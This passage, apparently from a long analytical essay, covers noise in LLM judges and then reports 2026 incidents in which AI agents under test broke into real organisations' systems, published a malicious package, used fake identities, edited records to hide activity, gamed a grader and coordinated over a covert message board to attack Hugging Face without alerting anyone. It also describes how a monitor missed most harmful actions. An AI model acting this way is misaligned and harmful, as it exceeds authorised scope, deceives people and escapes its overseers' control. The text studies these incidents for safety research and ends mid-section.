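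Other tests of model judges suggest much more repeat noise. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Over three runs on MT-Bench, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 and 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1, well below the 0.8 that researchers commonly want. However, alpha measures disagreement relative to the overall spread of scores, so it can be low when most answers deserve about the same mark. Ayyagari's main judge gave MT-Bench answers an average of 9.58 out of 10, which leaves little spread, so a low alpha on that test doesn't necessarily mean scores change much. Repeat noise also depends on what the model is judging. When DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 graded summaries, each model's repeat scores agreed closely for coherence but very little for fluency.

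Random sampling explains only part of the variation in model judgments. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that 40% of repeated questions got identical answers at temperature 1, with a range of 9.5% to 78.5% across model configurations. Differences between repeats accounted for at least half of the variation in only 30 of 414 combinations of configuration and question. The paper concludes that averaging repeats can't make a model's answers consistent across different forms of a question. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording a prompt affected a model judge's verdict more than repeating it did, especially when the judge had to give a rating instead of choosing an answer. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a judge can become more repeatable while becoming more sensitive to wording, so fixing one problem won't necessarily fix the other.

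Li (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, found that typing errors and reversed label order affected human judgments less than they affected models'. But models can also vary too little to imitate people. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found that models settled on stable, conservative strategies in two standard economics tasks, an auction and a decision about how much stock to order. Giving the models examples of human behaviour made them act more like people, but they still varied less.

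Moral verdicts also allow a rough comparison. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran models three times on the same personal conflicts, and their results imply that two runs would disagree about 3–9% of the time. People reversed 14% of their verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas. The models may have had easier cases, since the human dilemmas set one strong moral concern against another. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.4, below the usual setting of 1.

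### One model in place of many judges

The random variation between samples from one prompt is closest to what *Noise* calls occasion noise. A model also has fixed peculiarities, such as a tendency to excuse people who follow orders. Among human judges, such peculiarities would count as level noise or stable pattern noise, because they differ from judge to judge. If one model makes all the decisions, the same peculiarities apply to every case and become a bias of the whole system.

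Suppose the correct sentences in the earlier example are 50 months for robbery and 30 for fraud. The court replaces both judges with a model that sentences exactly as Judge Adams does, including one month of occasion noise. System noise falls from 9 months to 1, but the average squared error remains 81. Half the robbers used to get about 62 months and half about 38, and now they all get about 62, which is as far from the correct sentence as 38 was.

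The error has also become harder to correct. If Adams and Brown had heard cases together and averaged their sentences, they would have given 50 and 30 months, apart from small daily variations. Averaging the sentences from any number of instances of the model still gives 62 and 26 months. Under the old system, two robbers with similar crimes could compare their sentences and see that something was wrong, but under the model their sentences would match. Researchers can measure noise without knowing the correct sentence, but to find this bias they would need an independent view of what that sentence is.

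Using models from different developers may restore some variety. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), which had models assess the risk of doing business with merchants, found average biases from −0.33 to +0.77 points that persisted across test conditions. Using only the model at the top of that range would raise merchants' ratings by 0.77 points on average, while a mixed panel could cancel some of the bias.

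But different models can also share a bias. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar examination. All 29 graders broadly agreed on ten of the answers. The other five were answers to a question for which the grading rules didn't specify how to treat a correct conclusion that omitted a decisive section of the law.

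Two examiners gave the disputed answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The average scores of 22 of the 26 models were in or near the majority's range. Three fell in between, and one, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the third examiner's scores but didn't give them consistently. Models of every size, developer and price tended towards the majority view. This is a small test, with one disputed question and one dissenting examiner, but it shows how a panel of different models could agree closely and still leave out a reading that a qualified person holds. A candidate graded by one of the three examiners at random would have had a one-in-three chance of being held to the stricter standard, but with the models that chance would be close to zero, whichever standard was right.

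### Memory, mood and the number of actors

People can remember their earlier answers, so researchers disguise repeated questions or space them out. Ulery and colleagues waited seven months before repeating questions, and the kidney studies swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features. With a model, researchers can just send the same prompt in a new conversation.

Memory also helps people stay consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite research in which people saw leaders who abandoned a moral stance as hypocritical and less worthy of support. A person who remembers taking a stand therefore has a reason to keep to it or to explain the change. An instance that doesn't know what other instances have advised can't notice that its own advice contradicts theirs.

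Several answers within one conversation are not independent either, because the model takes its earlier answers as input for the later ones. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for five estimates in one response, each with a weight. In one recorded example, a model gave a 2% chance, when asked directly, that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. In a separate conversation, its five estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. These look more like a spread around one estimate than five new attempts. In another part of the study, asking for weights increased three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

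Mood, fatigue and surroundings cause some occasion noise in people. For example, Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that judges' sentences can vary with the outside temperature. Similarly, a typing error or an irrelevant earlier message can affect a model's answer. Human occasion noise therefore corresponds to both random draws and responses to irrelevant text in a model. An investigator can separate the two by resending exactly the same text, but cannot recreate a judge's earlier mood to run the same test.

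Occasion noise isn't always independent between people, since a hot day could affect every judge in a city. A misleading line in the instructions for every conversation could likewise affect all of a model's instances. With the instructions fixed, the random draws in separate conversations are independent, so researchers can estimate a rate from them more cleanly than from people who share an office and a climate.

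Repeating a test is also much easier with models. Only 404 of the 1,410 participants in the kidney study behind *Moral Change or Noise?* gave valid answers in three or more sessions. Ulery and colleagues' main retest collected 1,800 decisions. Ayyagari's design uses ten models, 500 prompts and ten runs, which produces 50,000 verdicts per judge on Arena-Hard alone.

Averaging can reduce occasion noise in both people and models. Jhang cites several human studies, including one by Vul and Pashler (2008), in which averaging two or more estimates from the same person could improve accuracy. Psychologists call this the crowd within. How much it helps depends on how much of the person's error is occasion noise. Suppose a person's error has a lasting part with variance s² and an occasion part with variance o², and different people's errors are independent. Averaging two guesses leaves an expected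 squared error of:

$$\text{same person: } s^2+\frac{o^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{two people: } \frac{s^2+o^2}{2}$$

A second guess from the same person therefore brings only o²/(s² + o²) of the improvement that a guess from a second person would, which is 1/81 in the court example. A second sample from the same model has the same limitation.

Even with the same error rate, a model running as many instances can make mistakes much faster than a person. In Ulery and colleagues' first test, examiners wrongly matched about one in 1,000 pairs of prints from different fingers when they considered the crime-scene print clear enough to support a match. At that rate, an examiner who compared ten such pairs a day would make a false match about every 100 working days, and colleagues would have time to investigate before the next. If a million instances with the same error rate each compared one such pair,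 they would make about 1,000 false matches at once.

### Judgment as sampling

Some theories treat randomness as part of human judgment itself, in which case people's judgments would vary even if nothing around them changed. One example is the Bayesian Sampler, a model of how people estimate probabilities. On this theory, someone estimating the chance of rain draws a few samples from memory or imagination, such as wet or dry days, and counts the wet ones. The person then combines the count with a general expectation that pulls the estimate towards 50%.

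Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give the resulting formulas. If θ is the person's underlying probability, N is the number of samples and β is the strength of the pull towards the middle, then repeated estimates have

$$\text{mean} = \frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = \frac{N\,\theta(1-\theta)}{(N+2\beta)^2}$$

With N = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 10% produces estimates that average about 17%, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. An underlying probability of 50% produces estimates that average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. Estimates vary most in the middle of the scale and least near the ends, so a graph of variance against the mean looks like an upside-down U. Repeated human estimates show this pattern.

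The theory also predicts a particular kind of incoherence. By the rules of probability, the chance of rain plus the chance of cold without rain should equal the chance of rain or cold. In estimates that follow the formulas above, the sum of the two separate probabilities is too high by β/(N + 2β) on average, or about 8 percentage points in this example. The distortions cancel in equations with the same number of terms on each side. People's errors follow this pattern too.

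Zhu and Griffiths looked for both patterns in four older models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2. They asked for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as England's weather on a random day or Greece leaving the European Union, and repeated each prompt five times at temperature 1. All four models made the same kinds of errors as people, and the variance of their answers also formed an upside-down U. The larger models had smaller errors and varied less. In the theory, a person who drew more samples before answering would improve in the same way.

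These results are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they seem. Any scale with fixed ends leaves little room to vary near 0% or 100%, so many processes would produce an upside-down U. Zhu and Griffiths note that someone who answered 50% to every question would produce a similar pattern of errors in the equations. A rival theory attributes the human errors to people misreading some of their samples. If they have a 1 in 12 chance of misreading each sample, the average estimates are the same as in the example with N = 10 and β = 1, so the model results can't show which theory is right. Zhu and Griffiths still favour the Bayesian Sampler for language models, because other research suggests that predicting the next word involves implicit Bayesian inference.

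People and models may also differ in where the random draw happens. The Bayesian Sampler assumes that a person draws several samples before settling on an answer. The models in this experiment had to respond with only a number, so the random draw selected the number itself. A model that reasons before answering is closer to the theory, because the considerations it happens to generate first can affect its verdict. If people reach moral verdicts in a similar way, they might sometimes reverse themselves without any change in mood or values, because different considerations came to mind. That would extend the theory beyond the probability judgments it was designed to explain.

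Even if the mechanism is the same, averaging repeated estimates would not remove the pull towards the middle. In the example with N = 10 and β = 1, if a person repeatedly judged an event with an underlying probability of 10%, their average would approach 17%.

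## Single-instance incidents and what rerunning them showed

An investigator with the record of one harmful run needs to know whether other instances would have done the same. In 2026 Anthropic reported seven runs in which a Claude model, working alone, broke into a real organisation's systems during a security test. Such runs were extremely rare among the runs the company searched. But when Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the worst run, the same model took severely harmful actions in most attempts.

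### Four break-ins during tests

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's testing partner was the company Irregular, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have, which is normal in such tests.

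Anthropic groups the runs into four incidents in an assessment from September 2026:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security firms that check new packages. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's database.
- An internal research model lost its practice target when the test environment shut the machine down. It went looking for the target, broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
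- Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with a nearly identical name. It did so in four separate runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented this. It then broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

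In each run, one instance worked actively for between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

Three cases were known in July, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to operational failures because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, the company had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too much on their stated beliefs.

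This is still a developer's account of its own models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff so that METR can conduct its own investigation. METR has since published two reports on the company, but neither is that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on an internal risk report. The other, from November, is about AI's role in Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the hacking inquiry.

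### Three rates for similar behaviour

Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests (July disclosure, quoted in Willison 2026). That search found six of the seven runs but missed a batch of transcripts that also turned out to have internet access, including the Opus 4.6 incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which included training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

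The first two rates below come from dividing these counts. The others are results from Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 scenario.

| What the rate covers | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| 7 break-ins in about 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
| 6 break-ins in about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Severe harm by Mythos 5 in the replication | 82% |
| Severe harm by Opus 5 in the replication | 31% |
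| Severe harm by Mythos 5.1 in the replication | 33% |

These rates have different denominators, so they don't contradict one another. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. Adding another billion transcripts of spreadsheet work would make the first rate look three times better without changing any model's behaviour. The overall rate combines two probabilities:

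$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{situation})$$

An overall rate of 1 in 69 million could mean that the model does harm in 82% of runs in which an exercise seems impossible and the internet is open, and that this situation arises about once in 56 million transcripts. It could also mean that the model does harm in only 1% of such runs, and that the situation arises about once in 690,000 transcripts. The search can't distinguish these cases, but a company about to put a thousand instances into that situation would get about 820 harmful runs in the first case and 10 in the second.

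An act can therefore be very rare overall and still be what the model typically does in a particular situation, as with model B's bad advice in the earlier example. The four Opus 4.7 runs fit this pattern. All four were attempts at the same exercise, and in each the model mistook the same real company for its target, so they are closer to one observation of a misleading situation than to four independent lapses.

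In the replication, another model acted as an auditor, simulating an internet and setting exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Severe harm meant faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Because the auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use.

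In every harmful run, the model wrote that something about its surroundings was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. The surroundings in the replication really were fake, which makes the harmful acts less worrying. But Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation while attacking real systems, so the model concluding that an environment is fake is not a reliable sign that nobody will get hurt.

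The models ranked differently on a second set of simulated tasks. These were ordinary software and data jobs that a model couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works. Mythos 5.1 never tried to break out, though it had done severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape more often than Mythos 5, at 70% against 59% in Anthropic's chart, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in all the replications. Sonnet 4.6's rate in the hacking exercises was only 27%.

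Later tests found lower rates in newer models. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Anthropic left a deliberate flaw in each of 26 sandboxes and ran six models through more than 1,700 scenarios. Mythos 5 misused credentials or files it found outside the sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and four newer models in 0.6–1.6%. The newer models also mentioned that they might be in a test in 43–67% of scenarios, compared with 29–36% for the older two. The researchers don't know whether the newer models improved because of their training or because they suspected a test.

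### Restarting a recorded run

To resample an incident, researchers give the model the transcript up to a chosen action and let it continue many times. The share of continuations that include a given act estimates a per-prompt rate, where the prompt is a history of perhaps a thousand actions. Researchers can also edit the history, for example by adding a sign that a website is real, and see whether the rate changes. They sometimes sample only the next turn. For longer continuations, another Claude model simulates the outside systems' responses.

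In the original transcript, the internal research model had worked its way through a stranger's systems when it saw the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and left it alone. Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of continuations, so the original decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks. At that rate, if a thousand instances had reached the same point, about 945 would have carried on for at least that long.

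Some of the instances that carried on might have stopped later. If instances had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, 43% of them would have stopped within a hundred actions. If the decisions were strongly correlated, an instance that carried on once might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

The model's earlier mistake was much more typical than its decision to stop. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and had wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed that stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

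In one version, the researchers told the model it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. When restarted from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Much of the harm in this incident may therefore have happened because the model had no approved way to stop.

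### Hints, plain statements and reminders

For Mythos 5, the researchers chose two points before it had done any harm, one when it was exploring the systems it could reach and one when it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. They added details, such as security certificates, that made the surroundings look either more real or more fake.

At the second point, signs that the target was real raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of continuations whichever evidence it saw. At the first point, it did so in between 74% and 89% of continuations, again with no clear effect from the evidence.

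A line in the context saying plainly that the host was live on the public internet, not an emulation, worked better. With that line, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Opus 4.7 responded to different information. It had written from the start that the company was real, so a registration record showing that the business was several years old made little difference. The model took some action against the company's systems in 69% of unmodified continuations and 67% of those with the record. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read data without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The model held back mainly when someone else raised the issue. Without such prompts, it questioned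 whether the system was part of the exercise, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of reruns.

Timing also affected whether Mythos 5 stopped. Anthropic inserted a message telling it to touch only the systems named in its task, then counted how many continuations stopped.

| Position of the reminder | Continuations that stopped |
| --- | --- |
| Last item in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
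| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in both the research model and Opus 4.7. A few turns of continued hacking were enough to make a model disregard an instruction it would otherwise have followed. Standing instructions usually come at the start of a context, so in a run like this one, which reached 1,881 actions, they could be hundreds of turns back. However, Anthropic only tested gaps of up to three turns.

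Two instances with the same weights and the same rule can differ greatly in how likely they are to follow it, depending on what each has just been doing. Testing the rule only in new conversations would not show this difference.

### Showing the evidence to a fresh instance

The researchers also showed new instances of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the history, each response that the original instance had received from outside systems. The new instances judged 79% of these responses to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% for new instances and 31% for the original, with the latter counting only the period in which it was debating the question.

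The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers asked the new instances directly whether the evidence looked real, while the original instance was working on something else. Still, the ability to recognise the evidence was already in the weights, and the context determined whether the model used it.

This qualifies the earlier point that a second instance of a model is a poor check on the first. It may be a useful check if the error comes from the first instance's history and the second doesn't see that history. One of Anthropic's monitors, a prompted Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in this incident because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only messages, commands and results, it flagged about half.

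Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The same monitor flagged the research model's run only because the model eventually identified the harm in its reasoning, and it flagged nothing when that reasoning was removed.

### Replaying the runs with newer models

Anthropic also restarted three of the transcripts just before the harmful actions, using other models, and sampled one turn. The percentages are the approximate share of samples in which the model didn't take the harmful action.

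| Starting point | Model from the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 commits to the malicious package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model turns to its target's neighbours | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 17% | just under 50% | 82% |

Opus 5 held back in about half of the samples on average, but it did so every time in one situation and almost never in another. An investigator who had only a transcript from the first situation would have concluded that the new model had fixed the problem.

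### What resampling can't establish

A resampled rate applies only after the chosen history has occurred. To estimate the chance of the whole incident, researchers would also need to start new runs from the beginning and measure how often they reach that point. The history may itself encourage the harm. By the time the research model recognised a real company, its context already held hundreds of actions attacking other people's systems. Replays with newer models have a further problem, because the new model continues from another model's actions, which it might never have taken itself.

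The choice of starting point also introduces a bias. Investigators pick moments when something went wrong or seemed about to, so the rates they measure are likely to be higher than rates from a randomly chosen point in the same run.

As with repeated samples of one prompt, extra continuations from one action are little help in estimating the rate fifty actions later. Anthropic notes that when it asks the model follow-up questions, several draws from the same action are highly correlated, so more of them would barely improve its estimates.

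The edits and the invented responses from outside systems can also look wrong to the model. Other models did most of the classifying, and the researchers couldn't check every label. They trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, and their results support that caution. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of continuations in one experiment. In another, which sampled a single turn and used a different measure, it went ahead about 77% of the time. The finding that evidence that the situation was real had little effect doesn't depend on which rate is more accurate.

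The experiments are weaker still as evidence about what the model believed. When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask Mythos 5 whether it might be doing harm, the model admitted the possibility in 13% of answers, or 27% when the question was described as a private note. Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak evidence of doubts it hadn't written down, but those tools can produce false explanations. Resampling at least measures the model's actions, which the people whose systems were attacked would care about.

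### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. It ran seven models on simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. Unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, and it had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

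The overall rate is 8%, but it combines models whose results differed widely. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two in a single run. By subtraction, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models had no recorded cases in 44 runs, an average of about nine each. That is too few to rule out misbehavior in any of them, since a model with a 5% failure rate would have no failures in nine runs 63% of the time.

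Mythos 5's rate of 21% is far above the rates from Anthropic's searches and far below the 82% from Anthropic's replication. The setting resembled the replication in some ways. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed, so an apparently impossible task doesn't explain every case. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against real people, because it hadn't previously seen a need to.

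The incident also shows that a few transcripts reveal little about the range of a model's behaviour. In the four incidents that Anthropic studied, no model tried to hide what it had done. But in AISI's test, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

The 43 Mythos 5 runs weren't fully independent. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. That agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. If the runs had been independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5's rate would be roughly 10% to 36%.

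## How divergence spread among instances in the Hugging Face incident

In AISI's test, a few later agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on a public website. Contact between instances had much larger effects at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, and no person directed the attack.

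Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on the messages and on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI published its own account the same day in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, at greater length, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

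### From one message to 700 agents

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

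Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages, and it left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed a grader would also check how they obtained each flag. Much of the work on the board went into getting around that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

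The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about the grader. On 10 July one agent found login credentials that users had exposed online, and the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers. After another agent posted a working copy of the method, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the end, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

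Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know. Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack a week later.

### A small share of all agents and nearly all of those exposed

The share of agents that joined depends on which agents the total includes. OpenAI withheld the exact number it launched, so the first row assumes 20,000, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" could mean.

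| Group | Size | Share that joined the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All agents launched | 20,000 or more | 3.5% or less |
| Agents that used the board by 13 July | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Agents on the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | over 90% |

As with the break-ins at Anthropic, the overall rate is the chance of reaching the situation multiplied by the chance of acting badly in it. With 20,000 agents, this is 6% × 58% = 3.5%. The 58% figure is lower than the 90% figure, probably because the 1,200 agents include some that finished before the attack or arrived after most of it was over. The 90% figure also counts agents that may have helped only briefly.

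If each agent had joined independently with a 3.5% chance, about 19 of the 533 would have taken part, but at least 480 did. This alone doesn't rule out independent behaviour, because the agents on the board may have been unusual from the start. In the earlier example, model B's instances all misbehave on the one prompt in 100 that triggers them, without any contact with each other.

The timing is harder to explain if each agent was responding only to its own task. The agents had different tasks and had started on different days, so they should then have turned to Hugging Face at scattered times. Instead, hundreds dropped other work and joined within hours of the post. They also used credentials and techniques that other agents had shared.

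The 700 participants are therefore not independent observations of the model's values, and the incident is closer to a single observation of whether agents on such a board would attack an outside company. The evidence that agents will build a board is better, because OpenAI's agents had already built one during training in May, and some of the July agents set up a smaller one about five hours before the main one. The agent that founded the main board didn't know about the smaller one.

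### What the agents wrote about joining

Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

- 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts.
- 25 had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour.
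- 21 mentioned helping peers or strengthening the group.

Most of these agents therefore expected to gain something for their own tasks. Helping others often helped them too, since a way to fool the grader would have worked for everyone. The investigators didn't check the labels in detail.

Concern for other agents is clearer in cases where helping could hurt an agent's own result. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make their own task fail but could give the others useful information. One had a large budget left and worried about wasting its chance to succeed. After others urged it on, it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many volunteers believed the grader would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they were giving up very little.

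The agents generally knew that they were exceeding their instructions. The investigators checked 10 to 30 transcripts and often found agents writing that the attack was out of scope. They found none that decided it was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent first. Another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. The investigators think the objector probably took part in the attack. If it did, its values would be hard to describe with a single score, because it objected to manipulating a person but helped break into a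 company.

OpenAI also quotes agents that left the board or refused to join, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Neither organisation says how many refused, but it can't have been more than about 53 of the 533 agents, and some of those may have stayed out for other reasons.

A few agents had a disproportionate influence. One sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. It focused on fooling the grader and left the coordination of the attack mostly to others. In another case, an agent stopped because it thought it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. A second agent, which had no more authority than the first, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on.

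### Why nobody told a human

An AI search of all the transcripts flagged ten cases in which an agent might have considered alerting a human. Between three and six of these were real, which is less than 0.5% of the transcripts. None of those agents alerted a human. One wrote that reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were a proper authority.

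If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, there would have been about 12 reports. There were none, so adding more agents to the board gave people no extra protection. The agents had no obvious way to report misconduct, so the model might still do so if it had one. A developer could test this by running the same situation again and giving agents a clear way to contact a person.

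### Weights, tasks, training and peers

Shared weights explain some of the similarity between agents. Newcomers often understood very terse messages at once, and the investigators suggest this may be because the writer and reader were the same or similar models. But tens of thousands of agents ran in the same tests, and most never used the board. Shared weights cannot explain why these particular agents were exposed, although they can explain why the exposed agents responded alike.

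The difficulty of the tasks helps explain that. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents with impossible tasks had a reason to search widely for another way to pass, and agents that reasoned at great length had more time to search.

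An impossible task wasn't enough by itself, though. If OpenAI had spread 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 of them would have had one of the 198 impossible ones, but only about 1,200 agents used the board. Participation in the attack also rose suddenly on 11 July without any change in the tasks.

OpenAI's training may have made the agents more willing to cooperate. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it believes that this legitimate teamwork generalised to unauthorised contact. Such contact became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. According to OpenAI, part of that training took place while agents were using the earlier message board. The company wiped that board in early July, but a day after testing resumed, new instances had built another. They had no memory of the old one, so the tendency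 to build one must have come from the weights and the situation. OpenAI's explanation remains a hypothesis because neither investigation included training a similar model without the multi-agent tasks.

An agent had also used someone else's credentials before the July board. During a training run in May, it used an exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file it needed. This suggests that some instances would have used other people's credentials without hundreds of peers doing the same, though this was a much smaller act than breaking into the company's servers.

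Peer influence is easiest to see in how agents adopted one another's habits. For example, two agents each created a folder where others could leave them messages. Nobody used the first folder. About eight hours after the second appeared, a third agent added its own. Within minutes, a fourth agent looked inside the third folder, decided to follow the new convention, and made one too. The transcripts show that the first two agents probably came up with the idea independently and that the fourth copied it. Without the transcripts, an investigator could easily have mistaken the second folder for imitation or the fourth for independent invention.

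It is less clear how much peers changed the agents' willingness to attack Hugging Face, because agents got both the means and encouragement from the board. An isolated agent might have been just as willing but had no working way in. To separate these effects, researchers could restart agents from just before they first read the board and show one group no messages, a second only the technical information, and a third that information plus the fact that hundreds of peers were taking part. Anthropic ran similar experiments on its own incidents, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't because OpenAI had locked the research model away after the attack.

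The explanations probably apply at different stages. Training left many instances ready to cheat and cooperate, some of them looked for help when they faced impossible tasks, and one agent's discovery spread through the board to hundreds that were unlikely to make it themselves. That would explain why only a small share of all agents diverged and why divergence rose suddenly among those on the board.

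The first agents could still influence new ones after being stopped, because their messages stayed on the board. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems.

### Limits of the investigation

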